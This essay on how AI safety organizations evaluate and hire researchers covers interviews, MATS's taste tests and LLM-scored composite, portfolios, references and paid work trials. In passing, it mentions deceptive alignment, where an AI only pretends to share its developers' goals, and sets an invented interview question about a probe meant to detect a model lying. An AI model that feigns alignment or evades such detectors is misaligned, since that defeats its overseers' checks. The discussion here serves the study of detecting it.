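AI safety researchers also struggle to agree on which proposals in their own field are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten of them to score research proposals written by a language model. When two researchers compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised their scores. Their revised judgements matched those of people outside the discussion only 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't improve agreement. For judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about, agreement was 68%.

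Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9% someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Careful reading would not have resolved the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize, or the 21% that arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

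Graders agree more often when one proposal is clearly stronger. In confident judgements made after discussion, they agreed 83% of the time when the scores differed by at least two points out of five, though this is based on fewer than 20 comparisons. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals from nine AI systems, and their scores correlated at 0.56. If the scores follow a bell curve, the experts would agree on which proposal is better in about 69% of pairs. An employer can therefore probably tell an excellent proposal from a poor one, but shouldn't put much trust in its ranking of those in between.

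### The research interview

Interviewers can judge a candidate's proposal and also ask for the reasons behind it. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, by Yong and Joseph, describes the questions candidates can expect. Yong is a former fellow of Astra, an AI safety fellowship, and Joseph works for Constellation, the nonprofit that runs it.

Some questions are about a candidate's past projects, such as what they would do differently and which experiment they would run next. Someone who mostly followed a supervisor's instructions may describe the method well but struggle to explain why the team rejected the alternatives.

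Other questions have no agreed answer. For example, an interviewer might ask how to detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. Yong and Joseph suggest that candidates first explain how they understand the question and what they would need to know, then propose a concrete first step and say what they are unsure about. An answer that only recites the right concepts is weak. Interviewers may also test whether candidates can tell a good objection from a bad one by arguing with them.

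The applicant who won a place in MATS's autumn 2026 cohort had a single 25-minute interview with OpenAI's stream, mainly about research taste. The day before, the applicant received a paper to present. The presentation and discussion seem to have taken about 15 minutes, and the rest of the interview covered the applicant's research interests. The interviewer brought up an essay from the application, which slightly surprised the applicant. The applicant had read the interviewer's earlier papers, but they never came up.

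Assigning every candidate the same paper in advance makes them easier to compare. But with a day to prepare, a candidate can get help from a friend or a language model, so the follow-up questions probably reveal more than the presentation. This interview had only about ten minutes for those questions.

*Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* reports that interviewers can learn a lot in a short time. Its author had run 70 to 100 interviews in a year, including for Apollo Research, and was surprised by how well they showed whether a candidate suited the job. A well-chosen question quickly reveals the limits of a candidate's expertise, and the author thinks it is very hard to pass for a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes without being one.

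That confidence may be justified for engineering, where an interviewer usually knows the right answer, but it is less justified for research taste, because the interviewer may be wrong about which idea is better.

Research interviews vary a lot even within one programme. One applicant to MATS's summer 2024 cohort received interview invitations from 12 mentors. The interviews usually lasted 15 to 30 minutes, but one took 75. Some mentors wanted to brainstorm research ideas, while others asked no questions and only offered to answer the applicant's. These differences make it hard to compare candidates across mentors. An employer can avoid this problem by using structured interviews, where every candidate gets the same questions.

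### An invented interview question

The following question is invented. A team has built a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity to detect when the model is lying. The probe correctly classified 96% of test statements, half of which were lies. The team then tried it on conversations in which the model played a dishonest salesperson. Half of the statements were again deceptive, but the probe classified only 55% correctly. What should the team do with the next week?

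A weak candidate fluently summarizes research on probes, then suggests more training data, a more complicated probe and a larger model without saying which to try first. Any of these might raise the score, but none would explain why it fell. When the interviewer remarks that more data usually helps, the candidate agrees and ranks it first.

A strong candidate asks what the training data looked like. The interviewer says that every lie was a simple false statement, such as "Paris is in Spain", and every honest statement was true. The candidate points out that the probe could score 96% by detecting false statements rather than deception. Such a probe would miss a salesperson who misleads customers with true statements.

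The candidate would first read 20 of the sales conversations to check that the team had labelled them correctly. Next, they would have the model copy out false sentences from a quiz. Copying a sentence isn't lying, so if the probe flags these sentences, it is probably detecting falsehood rather than lying. The candidate thinks there is a 70% chance that the probe is detecting falsehood and says the check would take an afternoon. If they are right, they would stop adjusting the probe and collect training examples of misleading truths.

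The interviewer again says that more data usually helps. The candidate disagrees, because more data of the same kind would have the same flaw. The interviewer suggests that the probe may fail in any long conversation, since it was trained on single sentences. The candidate agrees that this could be the explanation and proposes testing the probe on long, honest conversations. If length is the problem, the probe should do badly there too.

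A good scoring guide would give credit for any plausible explanation that the candidate can test with little effort. People who have worked with probes would still have an advantage, because they may have seen this flaw before. An interviewer could then ask a question from another area to see whether the candidate reasons equally well there.

### The MATS research taste test

In summer 2026, MATS required applicants to many of its empirical streams to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in what it calls the "nanobot scenario". Using a made-up scenario reduced the advantage of specialist knowledge. Applicants received a score for each of the test's two parts, a final score, and a label showing whether they had exceeded, met, come near or fallen below expectations.

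The applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort took a taste test that lasted about an hour and a half. It described a fictional situation involving AI, and candidates had to come up with hypotheses and decide which follow-ups mattered most. The applicant thought it tested whether people could reason well without becoming overconfident or giving too much weight to irrelevant information. It didn't seem possible to prepare for.

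Using fiction makes the test fairer to newcomers, but it may leave out much of what makes a researcher's judgement good. Nanda thinks taste depends partly on detailed knowledge of a field and often transfers poorly between fields. If so, someone could reason carefully about nanobots and still choose poor experiments on language models.

MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between scores on the two parts. MATS saw this overlap as a reason to consider dropping one part to save applicants' time. But two parts of a good test should agree, and a score based on both is more consistent than a score based on one, just as it is with two graders instead of one.

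Test scores were almost unrelated to the composite score from the application (correlation 0.03). This is odd, because half of the composite is for research skills, and people supposedly develop taste by doing research. Random error can't fully explain it, since the two parts of the test agreed fairly well. Range restriction may have contributed. The test may also measure general reasoning more than the judgement that comes with experience. Test scores did modestly predict mentors' rankings (AUC 0.63).

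MATS seems to have given such tests more influence since then. In summer 2026, each stream decided whether to use the taste test. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS gave empirical applicants one or two central assessments of research taste and technical skill before they could apply to any stream. MATS may therefore have rejected some applicants for low scores before a mentor saw their applications.

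### Nanda's research task

A long research task can show what candidates do when their experiments fail, which a short test can't. Applicants to Nanda's stream spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. They may take up to two more hours to write an executive summary, and they can study the field beforehand for as long as they like. Nanda suggests many problems but lets applicants choose, so he can also judge what they consider worth studying.

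Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. Typically, the applicant forms a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the results clearly. He looks for good writing, technical skill and taste (choosing interesting problems and making good decisions). He also wants applicants to be truth-seeking, sceptical and pragmatic. They can submit research they have already done, but he holds it to a higher standard.

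About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They spend the first three weeks part-time on reading, talks and small projects, and the last two full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chooses about eight people for the research phase, based largely on their sprint projects. Those eight spend 12 weeks writing papers in pairs, and he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week.

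The latest round with published dates was for summer 2026. Applications were due on 23 December 2025, the exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March 2026, and the research phase was to run from 1 June to 21 August (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). The planned number of participants was still about 32 for the exploration phase and eight for the research phase.

In two weeks, people have time to pursue an idea, find that it doesn't work and try another. The sprint should therefore reveal more about their judgement than the first task, and much more than an interview. But because they work in pairs, it can be hard to tell which of them chose the experiment that succeeded.

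Nanda says he does his best to assess people's potential, but he calls the application task "super noisy". Applicants with minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability have passed it, including five of his eight fellows in the summer 2025 cohort.

### Do interviewers reward people who agree with them?

An assessor may mistake agreement for good judgement. Yong and Joseph warn that interviewers may compare a candidate's research interests and instincts with the team's own. They recommend that candidates read the team's recent work, which helps them find out whether they would enjoy the job but also helps them say what the interviewer wants to hear.

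Nanda says he considers any application that shows strong research skill but is more excited by those that match his interests. He has become pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering models, and MATS's *Neel Nanda* describes his current approach as pragmatic and open to simple methods when they suit the problem. Someone who spent 20 hours on elegant reverse-engineering might therefore lose to an equally able applicant who shared his priorities.

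The *TASTE* data also suggest that researchers have favourite techniques. Baig and colleagues showed language models some of the researchers' ratings and asked them to predict others. The models often based their predictions on which techniques a researcher preferred, although seeing the ratings didn't consistently improve their accuracy.

Admission results are harder to interpret. The autumn 2026 applicant applied to nine streams and was rejected by eight, while the summer 2024 applicant received offers from five of the 12 mentors who invited them to interview. Mentors may have disagreed about these applicants' taste, but streams also have few places and differ in how many strong people apply.

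The usual defence is that a mentor and a fellow need compatible judgement. Nanda sees his main role as lending fellows his research taste, for example by helping them choose a problem or recognize a dead end. He can do this well only for research he understands and thinks worthwhile. A pair of fellows who kept disagreeing with him about direction would probably get little done in a 12-week project.

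This defence also weakens the case for testing taste, because a fellow who can rely on a mentor's judgement needs less of their own. The interviewer for *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* listened for remarks from mentors about better judgement or taste but rarely heard any. Mentors more often mentioned "strong and concrete models of AI safety", meaning a detailed understanding of the field.

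A mentor running a short project has good reason to prefer fellows whose judgement is compatible with their own, especially at MATS, where an applicant with unusual views can look for another mentor who shares them. An employer has less reason to do so, because its researchers may stay for years and eventually choose their own projects, and a team that hires only people who share its assumptions is less likely to notice when those assumptions are wrong.

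An employer could check whether its interviewers favor candidates who share their views. Two interviewers who disagree about a line of research could separately score the same recorded answers, some supporting it and some opposing it. If each gives higher marks to the candidates they agree with, the scores partly measure agreement. Interviewers could also ask candidates for the best argument against the team's research plan, which is hard to give if they have only memorized the team's papers.

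## What do past work and references show?

A finished project gives employers evidence of what a candidate actually did, which they can't get by asking what the candidate would do if an experiment failed. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that the leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey strongly urged job seekers to publish their work. Public work is one of the best ways for employers to find out whether someone can do the job.

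Non-academic work can count too. Apollo Research's *We're hiring* asks for "a proven record of authorship that speaks louder than credentials", such as shipped code or programs built from scratch. In 2025, Apollo's *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* listing made the cover letter optional and invited links to work samples. FAR.AI's *Research Engineer* listing accepts previous jobs, open-source code or publications as evidence of skill.

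### Reading a portfolio

In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, compares two imaginary applicants for an interpretability job. Both have a decent background in machine learning and interesting ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Hobbhahn thinks this makes a huge difference, even though the two have about five years of education in common. The employer can judge the second applicant's skills directly, and can infer that they finish what they start and probably enjoy the work, since they are applying to do more of it.

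A reviewer still has to decide how much a project proves. In one invented example, an applicant sends a replication of a paper about training a language model to refuse harmful requests. The paper reported that refusals rose from 60% to 95%, but the applicant's version reached only 78%. The applicant read the model's answers and found that many were blank. The paper's scoring program, unlike the applicant's, had counted blank answers as refusals. Scoring the answers the paper's way raised the applicant's figure to 94%.

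Rerunning published code is fairly easy, so a report that stopped at 78% would have been weak evidence of research ability. Finding the reason for the gap was harder and took good judgement. The project is clearly relevant to a team that tests models, and less so to one that works on theory. The reviewer checks the code's history and sees that a friend wrote the training program while the applicant wrote the scoring, so the project is good evidence that the applicant can evaluate a model but not that they can train one.

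The format of past work also affects what a reviewer can learn from it. Papers rarely mention the ideas their authors abandoned, so they often reveal little about research taste. A blog post can explain why its author dropped an idea, but its claims may be unchecked. A code repository shows whether other people could reuse the work, but it may not explain why the research question mattered.

### Palisade's short statements

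Reading portfolios closely takes time, so some employers ask applicants to pick out their best evidence. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tries to make policymakers aware of AI risks, did this in a 2024 listing for generalists to work on language models. Applicants had to use their cover letter to give evidence of exceptional ability and of aptitude for self-directed work, each in under 150 words.

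A reviewer can read both statements in about two minutes. "I graduated near the top of my class and care deeply about AI safety" gives them little to go on. "I found 31 wrong answers in a popular benchmark, and its maintainers accepted my corrections" is easy to check and suggests that the applicant is careful. (Both statements are invented.)

The 2024 request didn't say what kind of ability counted, so an applicant could presumably have cited a chess title. Palisade Research's 2025 listing for an *Infrastructure and Build Engineer* cut the limit to 120 words and asked for exceptional ability in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. The narrower request makes answers easier to compare, but the open version seems better for a generalist job, where the employer may not know what form talent will take. Both versions favour people who are good at promoting themselves,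 so they are safer for deciding whose work to read than whom to reject.

### Work that is hard to judge

Author order on a paper doesn't reliably show who had the idea or ran the experiments. Hobbhahn warns that some people join many projects to become more visible, without contributing. An employer can ask applicants to describe their part in each project in a sentence, then check with a co-author. The code's commit history also helps, but it can mislead if two people worked together at one computer. Interview questions about past projects, like those Yong and Joseph describe, can also reveal that someone did little of the work.

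Some good candidates can't show their work because it belongs to a company or a government. They can usually still describe the general problem, the decisions they made and how they checked the results. A former manager may be able to confirm this, and a work test can cover the rest. Employers shouldn't press for details, and a candidate who gives away a former employer's secrets may later give away theirs too.

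Free time is a bigger obstacle for many people. A three-month full-time project takes about 500 hours. At six hours a week, someone with a job and children would need more than a year and a half to finish it. Hobbhahn recommends doing projects through programmes such as MATS, which provide mentors, but MATS rejects the vast majority of applicants.

A MATS mentor who commented on Hobbhahn's post called CV screening "super noisy" and said it was easy to favour people whose achievements are visible. The mentor learned far more from a ten-hour task and accepted many applicants whose CVs looked mediocre. Ten hours is a lot to ask, but far less than 500. An employer that relies on portfolios could at least ask how long each project took and take that into account when judging it.

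### How MATS scored applications

According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the language model that graded MATS applications for summer 2026 sorted each applicant's skills into three levels. "Familiar" meant the applicant had come across a skill but gave no evidence of using it, "applied" meant they had used it in a project or job, and "expert" meant they had substantial experience, with evidence such as publications or leadership.

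These levels contributed to scores for broader abilities. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula for combining them on a scale from 0 to 4:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 if the applicant's research experience directly matches the streams they chose, 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it is distant. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes a different guide for policy and governance applicants, which replaces technical execution with analytical communication.

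Suppose a physicist scores 3 for research skills in an adjacent area, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Technical execution is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7, so the composite is

0.50 × 3 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.67.

Relevance has a large effect on the composite score. The physicist would have scored 2.30 if their research had been distant from the streams and 2.90 if it had been directly relevant. That 0.60 difference is greater than the 0.35 points they would gain by raising their machine-learning engineering score from 2 to the maximum of 4.

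MATS chose its weights by judgement. In *Are the composite weights right?*, it calculated which weights would have best matched the streams' decisions about whom to rank. These were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics, 15% for software engineering, 5% for soft skills and 0% for machine-learning engineering. The table compares the physicist with an engineer who has the opposite strengths.

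| | Physicist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills × relevance | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 | 4 |
| Software engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 2 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| Composite with MATS's weights | 2.67 | 2.88 |
| Composite with fitted weights | 2.98 | 2.51 |

The engineer scores higher than the other candidate with MATS's weights and lower with the fitted ones. The fitted weights aren't clearly better, because they come from a sample in which streams ranked only 65 people, and they matched those rankings only slightly more closely than MATS's weights did. The outcome for candidates like these two would therefore depend partly on a judgement about weights that there isn't yet enough data to settle.

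### What automated scoring may miss or reward

A language model can apply the same written criteria to thousands of applicants, but it relies on their own descriptions of their experience when it sorts their skills. Someone who "led the design of a training system" may score higher than someone who "helped keep training jobs running", even if they did the same work. The definition of "expert" may also disadvantage people whose best work is confidential, since they have fewer publications to list.

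Applicants can also learn which words score well. US medical schools face the same problem, and AAMC's *Data Driven Applicant Interview Selection* advises them to look for evidence beyond keywords and to compare an applicant's claims across several documents. The research organization RAND warns that existing methods of grading with language models can be biased and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialized scientific fields. Alignment research is one of those fields, and a model may be especially likely to misjudge unusual work.

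The model that screened MATS applications also advised streams on whether each of their applicants should advance, and it recommended advancing them in 91% of cases. According to MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, streams ranked only six of the 803 applications it advised them to reject. That suggests the model made few serious mistakes, but mentors could see its advice and may have followed it. The figures also exclude applicants who never reached a stream.

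An employer can look for such mistakes by having experts grade a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the model's scores. It could also alter a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of a job title, and see whether the score changes. Apollo's 2025 listing describes a more cautious approach, in which AI tools help screen CVs but a person still looks at every one.

### Polished work made with AI

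For *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, MATS ran applicants' writing through Pangram, which detects AI-generated text. Pangram flagged at least one piece of writing from 37% of the 2,104 applicants it checked. It flagged about a third or more of the answers to questions for empirical applicants, but only 7% to 12% of writing samples. Past writing may therefore be better evidence of how someone writes than their application answers are, although only a few hundred people sent samples.

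False accusations are a risk here too. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a university teacher tested 278 pieces of student writing from before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram correctly rated all of them as human. Its false alarm rate on such writing is therefore probably below about 1%. But the test didn't cover people who write something themselves and then use AI to correct their English, which is the case that worries MATS.

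Streams ranked 5% of applicants whose explanation of their top choices looked AI-generated, compared with 10% of those whose explanation looked human-written. MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers had marked the first group down for using AI or whether their applications were weaker, and it recommended a more explicit policy.

Detectors are less useful for code, since many employers want researchers to use coding agents. Tidy code with thorough documentation used to suggest a careful engineer, but an agent can now produce it quickly. In the invented replication, the most impressive step was deciding to read the model's answers after the score came out too low. A reviewer could ask the applicant what prompted that decision and which parts of the work an agent did.

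### What to ask a referee

A former supervisor may have watched a candidate work for years. EAF, the nonprofit that was hiring two analysts, called referees during its finalists' trial week. It considered the calls very cost-effective because they could reveal much of what a longer trial would. Referees were willing to discuss weaknesses, and their comments helped EAF understand the candidates' relative strengths and decide what to look into during the trial.

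No reference call decided whether EAF hired someone. But only four candidates reached the trial, too few to show that references rarely matter. Even if one check in five turned up something decisive, there would be about a 41% chance that four checks turned up nothing decisive.

EAF's callers used a checklist to ask referees how they knew the candidate, what they had worked on together, and what the candidate did well or struggled with. They then asked the referee to rate the candidate's performance from 1 to 10 and explain the rating. They also asked whether the candidate was among the top 5% of people the referee had worked with at their organization, and whether the referee would have any concerns about hiring them. For a research job, it would make sense to also ask who chose the research question and what the candidate did when a result contradicted their hypothesis.

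A rating of 9 means little from a referee who gives everyone a 9. One 80,000 Hours hiring manager therefore likes to hear from people who have worked with both the manager and the applicant, because the manager already knows how generous their praise tends to be (*Some surprising hiring practices I follow*). The question about the top 5% also helps, but not if the referee has supervised only six people.

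Asking references to rate several traits separately may add less information than it seems to. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows. Asking references to describe specific incidents is probably more informative.

Some employers also contact people the candidate didn't name. The 80,000 Hours manager finds a broad range of references very useful, and would include people with a conflict of interest but give their views less weight. A commenter who now turns down most of these requests for references objected that candidates might not approve if they knew. A request could also reveal to a current manager that the candidate is looking for another job. Someone who has signed an agreement not to criticize a former colleague may have to refuse without explaining why, and the employer could mistake the refusal for a bad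 sign. Asking the candidate's permission first would avoid the worst of these problems.

### When to check references

EAF considered calling referees earlier in future, and commenters on its write-up disagreed about the idea. One strongly advised against it, saying that early requests had put them off applying for jobs because they were willing to trouble their referees only a few times, and only in exceptional circumstances. Another replied that academic employers routinely ask for up to three references in the first round, and that supervisors can keep a letter on file and send it out each time. A defender of the idea explained that EAF would make the calls when choosing people for a trial, so a good reference check could save both sides a wasted week.

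Organizations check references at different stages of hiring. Anthropic checked them at the first stage for the fellowship cohorts starting in May and July 2026. MATS asks for two referees' contact details in the initial application for its January 2027 cohort, but contacts them only for some of the applicants who reach the second stage. Kaplan-Moss, in *How to Check References*, prefers to ask for references after deciding to make an offer, while negotiating pay.

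Waiting that long spares referees unnecessary calls, but by then a reference can do little except stop the hire. Bridgespan's *The Reference Check*, a guide for nonprofits, points out that references can also help an employer choose between finalists and plan how to support the person it hires. Calling every applicant's referees at the start would be wasteful, though, because two 20-minute calls for each of 1,000 applicants would take about 667 hours, compared with less than seven for ten finalists.

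EAF's proposal to call references just before a trial therefore seems best for employers that use trials. Other employers could call them before choosing between finalists. Either way, employers should be willing to wait until after an offer to contact a candidate's current employer.

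## What does a paid work trial reveal that shorter tests do not?

In a work trial, an employer sees firsthand how a candidate works with its own staff on its own problems, whereas a former supervisor can describe how the candidate worked elsewhere. Trials last from two days to three months, and then both sides decide whether to continue.

### What shows only in longer work

Most shorter tests start with a clear question and end when the candidate hands in an answer. Linear, a software company, gives finalists a paid trial of two to five days because it found initiative, good taste and a productive approach to problems hard to judge in an interview. It also wants to know who can adjust to a startup, where jobs and problems are often loosely defined. Alignment research has the same difficulty, since many of its problems have no agreed method.

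In a hypothetical two-week trial at a nonprofit that tests AI agents, the supervisor asks the candidate to find out why an agent that used to complete 31 of 50 tasks completed only 24 after a software update. The candidate reads the failed attempts, notices that several ran out of time, and on the third day hands in a note confidently blaming a shorter time limit. The supervisor replies that the note relies on a single run of each version, so the drop could be due to chance.

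A strong candidate runs each version five more times and gets averages of 28 and 27 tasks, so there was hardly any drop to explain. In the second week, the supervisor sets a different problem, and the candidate repeats the runs before looking for a cause. A weaker candidate might correct the first note just as well but make the same mistake on the second problem. Both would have received the same score on a take-home that ended on the third day.

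The supervisor also learns how independent the candidate is. Some people ask for help every hour, and others spend three days stuck on a problem that a colleague could have solved in five minutes. A candidate's normal pace takes longer to judge, because almost anyone can work unusually hard for a few days when they know someone is watching.

Candidates also learn about the employer during a work trial. In *Hi, I’m Holden Karnofsky. AMA about jobs at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky told prospective applicants in 2018 that the work was often solitary and that staff had to be open with criticism, including of their managers, which can make some people uncomfortable. Even after such a warning, applicants may not know how they will cope until they have worked there for a while.

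A simple calculation suggests how much each extra week adds. Suppose a researcher's results vary so much that their performance in any two weeks correlates at only 0.30. Their average over n weeks then correlates with their long-run performance at

√(0.30 × n / (1 + 0.30 × (n − 1))),

which is 0.55 for one week, 0.68 for two, 0.79 for four and 0.90 for ten. Most of the gain comes early. But the formula assumes that the first week is like any other, and in a new job it rarely is. People spend much of it learning how things work, so a very short trial partly measures how fast they settle in.

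### How long trials last

METR now holds two-day trials in person instead of much longer ones. Candidates for its *Research Assistant* job, which closed to applications in January 2024, could usually expect a final trial of a few weeks, and METR was willing to arrange the details with each of them.

FAR.AI's listings give the trial's length as either up to a week or one to two weeks, and it differs even between two versions of *Research Scientist*. Since the listings are undated, a candidate would have to ask which length applies.

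In 2024, Palisade Research asked generalist candidates to do a work trial of one to two weeks. Late that year it asked engineers for one to three weeks, and acknowledged in *Palisade is hiring Research Engineers* that this was "a big ask". In 2025, its *Senior AI Researcher* listing added a paid trial day before the main trial, which gives both sides a chance to stop before the candidate has to take one or two weeks off work.

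Trials are much longer at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research and once housed the team that became METR. *ARC is hiring!* describes the process in early 2022 as a two-hour interview and a day on site, followed by a longer trial where possible. By 2023, according to *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC was offering visiting positions of one to three months to assess whether people would suit a full-time job, and it expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. Visits now typically last ten weeks, and most of the team joined this way, according to ARC's current hiring page.

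| Organization | Earlier trial | Latest published trial |
|---|---|---|
| METR | A few weeks (until January 2024) | About 2 days, in person |
| FAR.AI | 1–2 weeks (2022) | Up to 1 week, or 1–2 weeks in some undated listings |
| Palisade Research | 1–2 weeks for generalists, ideally 1–3 for engineers (2024) | 1 day, then 1–2 weeks (2025) |
| ARC | 1–3 months (2023) | Typically 10 weeks |

Some of these differences probably come from the kind of work each organization does. A METR candidate can run an experiment and get a result within a day. Much of ARC's work resembles pure mathematics, where a good researcher may make no visible progress for weeks, so a two-day trial would reveal little more than an interview.

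### Open Philanthropy's three-month trial

The best-documented trial is the one Open Philanthropy ran in 2018 to hire research analysts. Applicants first went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview. The three-month, in-person trial began in September.

Muehlhauser reports that Open Philanthropy invited 17 people to a trial and 12 took part. He doesn't explain what happened to the other five, although one may have been the applicant Open Philanthropy hired without a trial.

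Participants received a salary and health insurance, and those from elsewhere got help with moving and housing. Anyone who didn't get an offer afterwards received three months of severance. A person who left a job to take part could therefore count on about six months of income.

Nearly everyone worked on the same large project, evaluating the likely impact of Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme. They also did at least one project chosen to match work they might specialize in. Between projects there were seminars, guest speakers, a forecasting workshop and a few outings. Open Philanthropy hired four of the 12 and offered to put some of the strongest applicants it had turned down in touch with other employers.

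In most cases, staff didn't feel they had a good sense of who would suit the job until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser doubted that they could judge this much sooner than four to six weeks in, even with a better process. He attributed the delay partly to the tests and partly to the job, which was still being defined.

An organization with well-defined work may need much less than two months to judge a researcher, because the employer probably spent some of that time working out what it wanted. The two-month figure is also an impression, since nobody checked whether decisions made after four weeks would have been different. An employer could check this by having supervisors write down a provisional decision every two weeks and comparing these with the final one.

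Participants told Open Philanthropy that the trial was more stressful than the organization had realized. Open Philanthropy had given them too few guides and, for some kinds of work, no finished examples, so they were unsure how it would judge them. Some tasks were frustrating and revealed little, although the team had tried to make them concrete and relevant.

These problems probably made each other worse. Being judged by an unclear standard is stressful, especially alongside 11 other people who want the same job. Stress can also hide ability, so the trial may have partly measured who copes best with uncertainty. That may matter in a job full of unclear problems, but employees usually don't face those problems with their jobs at stake.

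Open Philanthropy also designed the trial to find people who could do the job straight away. Muehlhauser suspected that several of the candidates it turned down could excel there later, and thought that better training materials would let it hire more of them. A long trial can therefore still reject people who could learn to do the job well.

Open Philanthropy decided not to run another trial on this scale any time soon. Karnofsky (2019) wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the organization was already hiring analysts again, this time without advertising. It expected to try out far fewer people each year and to design each trial around the individual.

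### Designing a trial

An employer first has to choose between real and standard projects. Linear gives candidates a project it plans to carry out, or one as close to that as possible. This is realistic, but two candidates may get projects of very different difficulty. Open Philanthropy's shared project made people easier to compare, but someone best suited to work on AI may have spent weeks on farm animals. A trial of a week or more is long enough for both kinds of project. Everyone could start with the same small problem, one that staff have already solved, and then move on to real work.

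The right amount of supervision is harder to choose. Constant guidance keeps candidates from showing independence, but without any they may spend a week answering the wrong question. In 2023, ARC's researchers mostly worked alone and checked in with an adviser about twice a week, which seems a reasonable balance for a long visit. A two-day trial needs much closer contact, since a misunderstanding on the first morning can ruin it. When EAF gave its four finalists a trial week, some tasks were too vague, which was especially hard to fix for the one candidate who worked remotely.

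It helps to tell candidates what matters in a trial. Automattic, another software company, tells applicants in its guide *What to Expect During a Trial* not to worry about missing deadlines they set themselves, as long as they report delays early. It also gives each candidate a "trial lead" who answers questions. An alignment organization, for example, could say that it prefers a well-explained negative result to an exciting one that doesn't hold up.

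Employers also need a rule for whom to invite. Porteous, who ran a hiring round for careers advisers at 80,000 Hours, planned to offer a trial of two to five days only to people with at least a 50% chance of getting the job. This spares unlikely candidates days of work. It is also efficient, because a trial is most likely to change the decision when the employer is unsure. For the same reason, a candidate almost certain to get an offer hardly needs a trial, so Open Philanthropy was sensible to skip it for its outstanding applicant.

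Running trials together lets staff compare people directly and share the work of preparing seminars and tasks, but everyone then needs feedback at the same time. ARC instead takes visitors throughout the year. In 2023 it had three permanent researchers and at most about three temporary ones, so each visitor could get a lot of attention. When trials run one at a time, though, the standard can drift, and a candidate in March may face a stricter judge than one in October. Written criteria and a few saved examples of past trial work would help.

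Paying for trials partly addresses the complaint that employers use them to get free work, and it lets a wider range of people take part. In 2022, ARC paid interns $15,000 a month, which was within its pay range for full-time staff. Paying properly also gives employers a reason not to hold unnecessary trials.

### Who can't take part

The main objection to trials is that many good candidates can't do them. Someone with a full-time job can take two days of holiday for a short trial, but a two-week trial may use up most of their annual leave, and for a three-month trial they would normally have to resign. An employer whose staff have savings and flexible jobs may not realize how much it is asking of candidates.

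Trials of one to three months are particularly awkward, because candidates give up a secure job without getting another. Eight of the 12 people in Open Philanthropy's trial didn't get a job there, and ARC expected about half of its visitors to leave. Defenders reply that an ordinary job in the United States isn't secure either. Open Philanthropy's regular employees worked "at will", so it could dismiss them at any time. But few people would resign to start an ordinary job if they thought it was as likely to end within three months as these trials were.

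Fewer than 1% of Open Philanthropy's applicants explicitly withdrew, which it took as a sign that it might have lost fewer good candidates to its demanding process than it had feared. This is weak evidence, because the vast majority of applicants never had to decide whether to do the trial, and people who couldn't move for three months may not have applied at all.

Carers may find even a short trial difficult if it is in another city. METR reimburses travel and lodging, but a parent still has to find someone to look after the children overnight.

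Visa rules can also prevent organizations from paying for trials. METR pays for them "subject to visa and other restrictions". In a reply to *EA-jobs interviews are used by organizations/companies as free labor*, someone from the Centre for Effective Altruism said that it always offers to pay for longer trials where this is legal, but sometimes can't pay people who travel to the UK without a work visa. About 40% of applicants in Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, and 30% of those who did best on its tests, would have needed a visa to work in the United States. Open Philanthropy found visas fairly hard to get that year, though its options had improved by early 2019.

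*After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes its author's experience as an applicant. The author spent 32 hours on one application, which ended without an offer after an in-person trial. They turned down a final trial at another organization and gave up on a third job because of visa problems. The employers were effective-altruist organizations and most of the jobs were not in research, but alignment nonprofits use similar trials.

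Long trials therefore favour students, people between jobs and people with savings. But abolishing them could be unfair to unknown candidates. An employer that can't watch people work will rely more on credentials and on candidates it already knows, and a trial may be an unknown candidate's best chance to prove themselves. This is a good reason to try making trials easier to do before abolishing them.

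### Making trials easier to do

The simplest remedy is a shorter trial. Two days are enough to see how someone starts on an unclear problem and whether they are pleasant to work with, but not how they respond to a setback in the third week. Reference calls can provide some of that information. An employer may well learn more from a two-day trial and two good references than from a one-week trial without references.

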